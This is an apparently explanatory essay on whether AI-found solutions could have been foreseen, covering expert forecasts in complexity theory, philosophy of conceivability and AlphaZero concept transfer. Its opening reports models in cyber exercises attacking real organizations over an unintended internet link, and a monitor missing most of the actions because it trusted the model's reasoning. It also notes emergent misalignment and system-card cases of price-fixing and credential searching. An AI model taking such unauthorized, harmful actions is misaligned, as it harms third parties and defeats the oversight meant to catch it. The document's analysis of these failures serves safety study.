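Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew about. The two companies had misunderstood each other.

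Above all, the designers assumed that the tests were isolated, and other decisions made sense only if that was true. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Nobody had carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic also notes that an exercise can look low-risk when all the companies in it are fictional.

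Whether the designers expected what happened also depends on how it is described. They expected the models to look for any way of reaching the target, since that was the task. They did not expect the search to lead to real organizations, mainly because they were wrong about the network. In the first three incidents, the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities, so the technical skill involved was not unexpected.

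In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it thought had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had revised this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model's behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, even with access to the model and its training data. Designers who have seen milder versions of a behavior may therefore still be unable to explain it after it occurs.

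Anthropic had published examples of such milder behavior in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. One model had justified taking part in price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Another had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore does not consider the incidents a new kind of failure, though it thinks they were more serious than anything in its earlier reports.

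An older and more general warning came from Lehman and colleagues, who in 2018 advised designers to look for ways a system could exploit seemingly innocent details of a test, and to supervise such systems carefully in safety-critical uses. Neither their advice nor the examples in the system cards was a forecast that a model would attack real companies from a misconfigured exercise. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. OpenAI's disclosure came too late to serve as a warning, because the incidents Anthropic has dated began in January and April.

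Better isolation would not have prevented every failure of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately given it access to.

### A low bar that still matters

Yudkowsky distinguished unpredictability from superior ability, and even very weak systems can surprise their designers. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their model of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the strategy was a byproduct of the way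 the player encoded its moves. The player did not have to be good at the game to find a harmful option that its opponents' designers had not guarded against.

Designers' failure to expect a solution is weak evidence of how capable the system is. It depends more on how much they had thought about the task and how well they understood the test. The same researchers noticed that experienced people in their field develop better intuitions but still get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

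Designers' expectations matter for safety because designers usually choose the precautions. An outside expert who could have predicted the problem is no help if nobody asks in time. (Whether designers are legally responsible for behavior they did not expect is a separate question.) In 2001, Ronald and Sipper responded to this kind of uncertainty by proposing that any product using a technology that passes the emergence test should get a stringent review of its testing before it goes on sale.

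Anthropic has since added a test exercise with a misconfigured network and no permitted solution. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps.

But designers do not have to foresee every trick. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking how fast each family of programs copied itself in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked regardless of how a program had got through the earlier test. Cutting off the internet is a similar precaution, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. The designers would have needed only to make sure the connection was closed, without guessing which systems a model might attack.

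A precaution can also fail because it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the system it monitors. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without that reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

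## What experts in the domain could have predicted

People who have spent decades on a subject often see possibilities that a system's builders miss. Whether experts could have predicted a solution depends on what these people would have said beforehand. Theoretical computer science is a good test case because OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to settle many of its best-known open questions in the autumn of 2026, and several specialists had already written down what they expected.

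An expert might predict four things about an open question: whether someone will settle it by a certain date, which answer is true, which method will work, and the solution itself, meaning the proof or algorithm. A mathematician may be sure that a conjecture is true but expect no proof for a century and have no idea what the proof will look like.

### Whether anyone will solve it

The field's most famous question, P versus NP, is still open. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 2010 *New Scientist* magazine looked at 18 solved conjectures and put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50%. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) discusses a larger attempt by Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, who studied 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. The simplest model that fit the data gave every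 open conjecture a 1% chance of being solved each year. They thought the data were too poor to support a meaningful conclusion.

At that rate, a conjecture has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being solved in a given month. The chance that three unrelated ones are all solved in that month is less than one in a billion, yet three famous hypotheses were solved in October 2026. The model assumes that each conjecture is solved independently, so it doesn't allow for a new tool that works on many of them at once. Ivan Gusev, a reader of Lipton's post, had suggested in 2019 that the chance of a solution might jump whenever a new tool arrives.

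Individual experts did not do much better on timing. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and checking them. He now says he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves within five years. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he still predicts that he will not live to see a proof that P differs from NP, whether by people or machines.

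Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch, of the University of Maryland, has reported his own predictions of when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. According to the conjecture, distinguishing puzzles where nearly all the rules can be met from those where hardly any can is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he was thinking of another 10 to 20 years, but the proof arrived within months.

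Predicting that a problem will be solved can require expertise in a different domain from predicting its answer. Fortnow and Gasarch are experts on the mathematics, but the timing depended mostly on AI systems the companies had not released. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI said its model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and produced full or partial results on 372 families of them. So even someone who knew exactly how strong the model was, but not which problems suited it, might have given any one problem about a one in ten chance of a full or partial result.

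### Which answer is true

The three hypotheses that fell in October 2026 all concerned the number of steps a computer needs.

- 3SUM: given n numbers, do any three add up to zero? A well-known method takes about n² steps. The hypothesis was that no method takes n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992.
- APSP (all-pairs shortest paths): what is the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points? The standard method takes about n³ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method takes n^(3−ε). Anthropic found one that takes about n^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers.
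- ETH (the exponential time hypothesis): the problem 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis was that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some c above zero. OpenAI found an algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, where the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n.

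About two years earlier, Gasarch had written a note saying that he believed all three hypotheses and that other researchers widely believed them too. He did not publish it until after the event, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (November 2026). The delay gives little reason to distrust the forecast, because it was wrong about all three.

Gasarch's note gives two reasons for believing that P differs from NP. Many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and a fast algorithm for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, would make every problem in NP easy, which he found hard to believe. For the other three hypotheses, he had only the failed attempts and his own opinion. He wished for a theorem that would tie 3SUM to a huge class of problems in the same way, but he knew of only 15 to 20 problems that are hard if and only if 3SUM is.

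Failed attempts are still evidence. Barak (2012) argued in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that theorists can be too skeptical if they refuse to hold any view until they have a proof. But failed attempts are mainly evidence about what people can find with the methods they have tried, so they are a poor guide to what a different kind of searcher will find.

How wrong the experts were depends on how one states their prediction. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², ignoring constant factors. An expert who had said "nobody will find a much faster way to solve 3SUM" would still be right. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that no method solves it in n^(1.5−ε) steps. Likewise, Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, which is also one of the hardest problems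 in NP.

Someone can also believe a hypothesis and still expect that any news about it will be a refutation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theorist is 90% sure that ETH is true. If it is true, the theorist gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a proof within two years, because such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. If it is false, the theorist gives a 5% chance that somebody will refute it in that time by finding a fast enough algorithm. The overall chance of a proof is then 0.09%, and the chance of a refutation is 0.5%. If the theorist hears only that somebody has settled ETH, their probability that it is false should rise from 10% to about 85%.

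Gasarch asked a question like this in a 2018 poll of 124 people, mostly computer scientists and mathematicians, and published the results in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. He asked those who believed that P differs from NP to imagine three eminent theorists coming to their door at 3 a.m., announcing that somebody had settled the question, and leaving without giving the answer. Of the 89 who replied, 72 kept their view and 17 switched. Fortnow said he would assume that P differs from NP if the visitors worked on proving problems hard, but that visitors who worked on algorithms "might be a different story."

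### A minority view that turned out right

Ryan Williams, now at MIT, had doubted part of the consensus for years. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is a stronger version of ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH. Under SETH, roughly, no method does much better than trying all 2^n combinations as the conditions in a SAT problem get longer. In slides from about 2014, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams wrote that he believed SETH was false and that this was the minority opinion. He joked that there was no chance of anyone proving him wrong in his lifetime. Doing so would require a proof of SETH, which would also settle P versus NP.

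Williams later published a list of likelihoods for open questions in the field. He gave only 80% to P being different from NP, and 45% to the corresponding claim for problems that take exponential time (NEXP different from EXP). He warned, in a passage quoted by a Stack Exchange user, that the numbers were not rigorous and that readers should pay more attention to how the problems compared with one another.

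He explained his reasoning to Ryan Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview from before the refutation. He said new algorithms surprise theorists all the time, whereas a *lower bound* (a proof that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps) usually confirms what everybody expected. After enough surprises, he had stopped trusting his intuition about what algorithms cannot do. He had doubted SETH because other problems as hard as SAT had algorithms faster than trying every possible solution, and he saw no reason SAT should be different.

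In *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow accused people who argue from past surprises of cherry-picking, since the great majority of theorems had turned out as theorists expected. He wrote that all the major surprises had come in the first two decades after researchers posed P versus NP, with none as big since the early 1990s. Some later proofs had been surprising, he added, but "the theorems themselves surprised no one." Williams had put the chance that P equals NP at 20%, and Fortnow thought it was close to zero.

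Fortnow was defending the belief that P differs from NP, which nobody has refuted. But anyone who concluded from the quiet decades that the big surprises were over would have been badly wrong about 2026. Williams's rule was more accurate, since the refutations of 3SUM, APSP and ETH were all surprising algorithms.

But Williams's disbelief was not quite a forecast. He told Peterman that whether SETH was true was almost irrelevant to him, because assuming it was false led his thinking in useful directions. SETH's supporters were not necessarily predicting that it would turn out to be true, either. According to Williams, Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, stressed that he had deliberately called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture, to get people thinking about a question at the edge of their understanding. When researchers adopt a belief because it is useful for research, we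 should ask them for a probability rather than infer one from the belief.

### Which method will work

In November 2026 Anthropic resolved an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP by proving that VP differs from VNP. The problem concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. Both multiply one number from each row and column in every possible way and add up the products. The *determinant* puts a minus sign on half of the products, which lets a computer find the total quickly through cancellation. The *permanent* has no minus signs, and nobody knew a fast way to compute it. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid with additions and multiplications takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) of them, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

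Theorists had long expected that P does not equal NP, but many of them expected the proof to use different methods. The best-known approach was geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni developed to separate the permanent from the determinant and, eventually, P from NP. In Gasarch's 2012 poll, 11 people named this program when asked what mathematics would settle P versus NP, and eight alluded to its mathematics in his next poll. Fortnow reports on Computational Complexity that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, which is central to that program. The proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalization, a technique that experts had known for decades and that Fortnow surveyed in 2000.

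An expert who knows the result may still guess the method wrong. The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colors that can cover a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that it was between 4 and 7. Then they ruled out 4 with a network of 1,581 points found by computer. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised the minimum again, he assumed it had searched for a larger network. Instead, OpenAI had shown that any coloring with five colors could be turned into a better-behaved kind of coloring, and that no coloring of that kind exists. Other mathematicians had studied similar colorings, but OpenAI was the first to use them to rule out every coloring with five colors.

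Sometimes an expert doesn't consider a possibility at all. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method. Researchers had been lowering the exponent since 1969, and by August 2026 it stood at about 2.3712. In October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Gasarch then expected that either somebody would lower it further or nobody would for a while, in which case he would start to think that 2.25 was the true limit. In November OpenAI proved that any method built from the four basic operations of arithmetic needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch wrote that it "never occurred" to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal.

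He had thought 2.25 might well be the right answer, and he would presumably have given a number if a colleague had asked him the chance of such a proof, so it would be misleading to put his probability at zero. In an open test, though, the proof would have fallen under "something else". This result is also an exception to Williams's rule about lower bounds, because many researchers had long hoped that the exponent would turn out to be 2.

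In mathematics, an expert cannot predict a complete proof before anyone has found it, because being able to write the proof down means having solved the problem. A Go professional, by contrast, can name a move without being able to show that it is good. Algorithms are a little easier to predict than proofs, because a researcher may have a procedure in mind without knowing whether it is fast enough.

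### Consensus, best expert or any expert

Experts disagree, so the definition also needs a rule for combining their answers. The rule could require that the typical expert, the best expert, or at least one expert gives the solution the threshold probability or higher. With a 10% threshold, a refutation of SETH was certainly predictable under the any-expert rule, and probably under the best-expert rule if Williams was the best expert. We can't be sure about the typical-expert rule, because Gasarch's poll didn't ask about ETH or SETH, though the theorist Paul Beame suggested doing so in his comments on it.

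The consensus also depends on who counts as an expert. Gasarch separated the people he knew had thought seriously about P versus NP from everyone else. In the table, "has a fast algorithm" means the problem is in P.

| Question | Experts | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Does P differ from NP? | 99% yes | 87% yes |
| Can computers do without random choices and still be about as fast (P = BPP)? | 98% yes | 60% yes |
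| Does comparing the structure of two networks (graph isomorphism) have a fast algorithm? | 70% yes, 23% no | 40% yes, 60% no |
| Does factoring whole numbers have a fast algorithm? | 31% yes, 62% no | 35% yes, 65% no |
| Will somebody settle P versus NP before 2100? | 55% yes | 69% yes |

The experts differed most from the other respondents on randomness, where only the experts were nearly unanimous. In October 2026 OpenAI proved L = RL, a related statement about computers with very little memory. That result fits the experts' view, although Gasarch had remarked in 2019 that L = RL seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier and might not even be true. On factoring, the two groups gave almost the same answers, so expertise seems to have added little.

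The best-expert rule only works if people can pick out the best expert in advance. Choosing Williams now because SETH turned out to be false would rely on hindsight. He also gave 80% to the claim that NEXP equals coNEXP, which Fortnow found hard to fathom. It would mean that certain very large problems have checkable proofs for "no" answers as well as for "yes" answers. Nobody has settled that claim, and one success on SETH is little evidence that he is right about it.

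Experts also influence one another. Williams told Peterman that he had originally put the probability that P ≠ NP at about 75%, and raised it to 80% after his college classmate Scott Aaronson objected. Averaging such answers may make a field look more certain than its members would be if each answered alone.

The any-expert rule has the opposite fault, because in a large enough field somebody will have suggested almost anything. In a 2018 poll, Oliver Friedman predicted that a neural network would discover the proof about P versus NP, and that people would be able to check every step without understanding why it was true. Bogdan Grechuk expected that within 20 years mathematicians would press a button and either get a proof or give up on the theorem. Grechuk's forecast looks good eight years later. But the poll also drew predictions that a combination of combinatorics, physics and neural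 nets would settle P versus NP, and nobody in 2018 could reliably tell which predictions to act on.

The any-expert rule may still be the most useful one for choosing precautions. A safety team can list every danger that any specialist names and then decide which ones deserve money and time, though many will be false alarms. A team that waits for a consensus will have a shorter list, but in this case that list would probably have left out ETH.

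### Forecasts that researchers collected beforehand

Blog posts and polls are a haphazard test of what experts could have predicted, because nobody chose the questions with the later results in mind. Social scientists have run more careful tests. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at an online task under 15 different incentives. The task was to press two keys in turn for ten minutes. The experts first saw the results for three other payment schemes.

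The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's accuracy was not related to their citations, academic rank or field. Experts did better than non-experts at predicting the actual scores, but no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. The experiment made foresight easier, however, because the experts knew exactly which treatments the economists had run and only had to estimate their effects.

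AI safety researchers were worse at anticipating a stranger result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The strongest model misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans.

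This was a closed test, so the respondents had the result in front of them and still did not expect it. They would almost certainly have done worse on an open test. But a rating of "surprising" doesn't show whether they would have given the result a probability of 1% or 15%, and that difference could decide whether it counts as expert-predictable.

Other studies have compared people with language models. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) gave 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts that were identical except that one reported altered findings. The neuroscientists picked the genuine one 63% of the time, and language models averaged 81%. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) had human experts and a model they had trained for the task predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on benchmarks. On a set of questions about language processing, the experts were right 49% of the time, no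 better than chance, and the model was right 64% of the time.

If models can forecast results better than specialists, a panel that includes a model may find more solutions predictable than a panel of people alone, in which case it would no longer measure what people could have predicted. Both studies also offered only two choices at a time. Picking the more likely of two findings is much easier than listing the ways a capable system might carry out a task, so good scores on the first do not show that people or models can do the second.

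### Surprise and effort

A low stated probability measures how surprised an expert would be, not whether the expert could have found the solution with more work. Williams, for example, spent years trying to refute SETH. Three of his attempts failed but led to other results. In 2003 he tried to turn SAT into the problem of finding triangles in a network. Each link in the network could carry too little information for this to work, but the attempt gave him a faster algorithm for another hard problem. In 2010 he tried writing SAT problems as polynomials, which led to one of the surprising proofs that Fortnow later listed. In 2013 he attacked a related problem about lists of zeros and ones, which led to a faster method for APSP, though not one fast enough to refute the APSP hypothesis.

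So an able expert who expected the right answer and worked on the problem for a long time still did not find the algorithm. Yet other theorists posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement, and a month later John D. Cook (2026) described a still simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, so it is hard to argue that the solution required ideas the field could not have reached. Perhaps experts would have found it in another five years, or if more of them had shared Williams's doubts. A confident consensus can prevent a field from finding a solution, because few people spend years looking for an algorithm they believe does not exist.

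Williams's best-known recent result shows the same gap in the opposite direction. In 1975 researchers showed that a computation of T steps can be done with slightly less than T units of memory, about T/log T. Many theorists came to think that this was close to the best possible. Nearly 50 years later Williams proved that about √T is enough. He told Peterman that he long assumed he had made a mistake, and that he was not entirely confident in the proof even when he submitted it to a conference. One of the two colleagues he asked to check it would not read past the abstract. Shortly before he found the proof, Williams would presumably have given the theorem a very low probability, so on this evidence it was not expert-predictable.

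## What any human could in principle conceive

A solution can surprise every expert and still be within human reach, as Ryan Williams's theorem about memory was. A solution is *humanly conceivable* if some human could think of it and understand it, given a stated amount of time and stated aids. The definition needs these limits because every solution would count as conceivable without them.

### Why the sense needs limits

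People can write any finite design as a string of characters, whether it is a circuit, a drug recipe or a plan of action. Someone with unlimited time could list all the one-character strings, then all the two-character strings, and so on until they reached the design. With an alphabet of 30 characters there are 30^n strings of length n, so the list reaches any particular design after a finite number of steps. Even someone who understood none of the strings would eventually write down a cure for every curable disease, among many meaningless strings. The output of a digital computer is also a finite string, so they would eventually write down anything an AI could propose.

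A time limit rules out the clerk, who at one string per second could get through only the strings of up to five characters in a working life of 80,000 hours. But it also excludes some solutions that people would easily understand and couldn't find by hand in that time, such as the prime factors of a 600-digit number.

The definition also has to state how many people may work together. Extra people hardly help with blind listing, since a billion clerks would get no further than eleven characters, but they help a great deal when the work divides into parts that somebody understands. Probably no single engineer could design every component of an airliner, so a rule that counted only what one person can understand would make airliners inconceivable. A more sensible rule is that somebody understands each part and somebody understands how the parts fit together.

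The aids a person may use are harder to limit. If they include the AI whose solutions are in question, the person can conceive of anything it can explain just by asking. The limit should therefore allow aids that store, calculate and check, such as a pencil, a library or a calculator, and exclude those that come up with the solution. Some tools do both, such as a program that tries a million variations on an engineer's sketch, so the people running a test have to list the permitted aids.

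Finally, the person has to grasp the solution. In the weaker sense used so far, this means understanding what it consists of, which rules out the clerk even if the right string turns up on the first morning. Requiring the person to also grasp why the solution works would exclude much of what people use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. A chemist in 1899 could conceive of aspirin as a treatment, but would have needed decades of further biology to conceive of Vane's explanation.

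### Can people understand whatever can be explained?

Philosophers who disagree about the limits of human thought are mostly arguing about the stronger requirement, with generous limits on time and aids. The physicist David Deutsch takes the most optimistic position. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's argument has roughly four premises:

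1. Everything in nature has an explanation.
2. If one mind can understand an explanation and another cannot, they differ either in speed and memory or in the kinds of thinking they can do.
3. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
4. No kind of thinking is closed to people, because human brains are already universal.

He concludes that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, saying that only superhuman minds can understand some things amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

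The third premise is doubtful because a computer can extend what people know without extending what they understand. Suppose a computer produces a proof ten billion lines long. A mathematician can check any line and have good reason to trust the rest, but may not understand why the theorem is true. Deutsch could reply that people find shorter explanations at a higher level, as they explain a storm without following each molecule of air. They often do, but his conclusion requires such an explanation to exist in every case, which the four premises do not establish.

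The fourth premise depends on what "universal" means. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, but a child could do that for a calculation in quantum theory without understanding any physics. Deutsch distinguishes this ability from the ability to create explanations, which he thinks is also universal and which humans seem to have acquired in one jump. He guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer of the same kind. If so, people could in principle understand any solution an AI found, although it might take them a thousand years.

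In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if minds of that type cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form a concept of it. In his view, they cannot reach it through introspection, which reveals experiences but not the brain, or by observing the brain, which does not reveal experiences. Inferences from what they observe lead only to more physical properties. Because the missing property would be an ordinary part of nature, McGinn can answer the charge that his view is supernatural.

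One possible reply is that dogs cannot ask about electrons, whereas people have asked about consciousness for centuries. Another is that scientists have used mathematics to form concepts such as curved spacetime, which nobody has seen or found by introspection. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel objected to one of McGinn's arguments that human closure is possible, and also argued directly against McGinn's conclusion. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn on both points.

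Even if McGinn is right that humans cannot reach a theory of how brains produce consciousness, it doesn't follow that they cannot reach a solution. Anesthetists have put patients to sleep since the 1840s without such a theory. They know what to administer and what happens next, which is all that the weaker sense of "grasp" requires. The missing theory might still matter in practice, because someone who had it might think of treatments that nobody else would.

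### What people cannot imagine

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert distinguishes what people cannot know from what they cannot conceive. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago had, but everyone understands the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question at all. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires ideas that are as basic as the idea of a question but that people will never be able to imagine. He suspects that it does, for three main reasons.

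The first is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna. Wolpert admits that modern science looks like a large exception. He suggests that tools, language and culture have built on one another and greatly enlarged people's original abilities, but he doubts that they have added wholly new kinds of ability.

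Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he calls crude. Every other species we can judge lacks the abilities needed to understand all of physical reality, so we probably lack them too. He appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will be like the previous n. With a billion species, this is close to certainty. But the rule treats humans as one more random sample from the same population as the other species. Before humans evolved, it would also have made it almost certain that the next species would not build telescopes.

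His most original reason concerns the form of mathematics. Every proof that people have written is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, which is also the form of human language. Wolpert finds it suspicious that the deepest structure of the universe fits a tool people developed for talking to each other. The apparent fit may reflect our own limits, just as an ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might think pheromone trails were enough.

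This could be true of reality as a whole, but it is less convincing for the solutions an AI proposes. A program on an ordinary computer also works with finite strings, so people could at least write down any design it outputs. Wolpert's worry could still apply to the reason the design works.

He does not think that present human reasoning can settle the matter. People can never rule out that something is inconceivable to them, and in practice they cannot confirm it either. He hopes that other minds might help, such as whales, extraterrestrials or the AIs that people build, and proposes asking them. But if an AI explained a supposedly inconceivable idea and people understood the explanation, the idea was conceivable after all. The AI would have to give indirect evidence instead, for instance by repeatedly building things that work but that no human can understand.

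### Predicting an idea and being able to have it

One of Wolpert's examples is really about prediction. He imagines AI programs that make binding contracts with one another in computer code, and points out that no general method can work out what such a network will do. People could still describe each possible outcome, but could not tell in advance which one would occur.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the future course of history. He supported the second premise by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine,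 can predict its own future results before it reaches them. Anyone who could state a future discovery, together with the grounds for it, would already have made it.

Popper's argument limits only what people can predict. In 1890 nobody could have predicted special relativity without working out the theory, but humans were able to conceive it, since Albert Einstein published it 15 years later. Popper even assumes that people will have the ideas they cannot now predict, because otherwise their knowledge would not grow.

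Popper's argument also does not rule out coarser forecasts. Someone in 1890 could reasonably have expected physicists to revise their account of light and motion, without knowing how. People can also think of an idea without predicting it, as when a novelist invents a machine without expecting anyone to build it. So if an AI finds a solution nobody could have forecast, Popper's argument gives no reason to think people could not have found it themselves.

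### Perfect play that looks senseless

Chess is a better test than philosophy because computers can determine the best moves in some positions with certainty. An *endgame tablebase* is a database that gives the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming both sides play perfectly. A computer builds it by working backward from checkmate. It lists all the legal positions with the chosen pieces and marks those in which Black is checkmated. It then marks the positions from which White can reach a marked position in one move, then those in which every move by Black leads to a marked position, and so on. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

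Complete tablebases for chess endgames with up to seven pieces have existed since 2018, and there are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven. Some results contradicted long-standing expert opinion. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed a defensive setup with which a knight could draw against two bishops. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves.

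The longest forced checkmate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins that Lewis Stiller had found by computer. He compared the experience to learning the meaning of life, "but it's in Estonian", and thought that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner did.

Whether a human could conceive of such a win depends on whether that means the individual moves or the whole strategy. Each move is easy to think of, since a player has at most a few dozen legal moves in most endgames. A complete winning strategy is much harder because it needs an answer to every defense. If checking a position took one second, one person would need about 13 million years to go through the seven-piece positions once. A billion people could do it in five days, if somebody could organize them. The strategy is therefore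 far beyond one person working by hand but might be within reach of humanity as a whole.

The stronger requirement, to grasp why the moves work, is harder to apply. In one sense, they work simply because each leads to a position from which the opponent cannot escape, and anyone can understand how the computer established this. But players lack a plan they could remember and use without the table, though nobody has proved that no such plan exists. The English grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on tablebase analysis, so people can learn at least some of what the tables contain. The longest wins are still the best candidates for solutions that work but have no explanation small enough for a person to grasp.

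### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that researchers can detect many human chess concepts in its neural network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v and looked for the v that solves this problem:

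minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the activity inside the network at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the activity at the same step of a rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, makes most entries of v zero, which keeps the concept simple.

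The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of each concept, tested it on others, and discarded 97.6% of the candidates based on the results. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

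Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles based on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
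|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the natural move was to bring a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, before moving it to the good one. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster chose the natural move but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the analysis. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of the four new ones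 afterwards.

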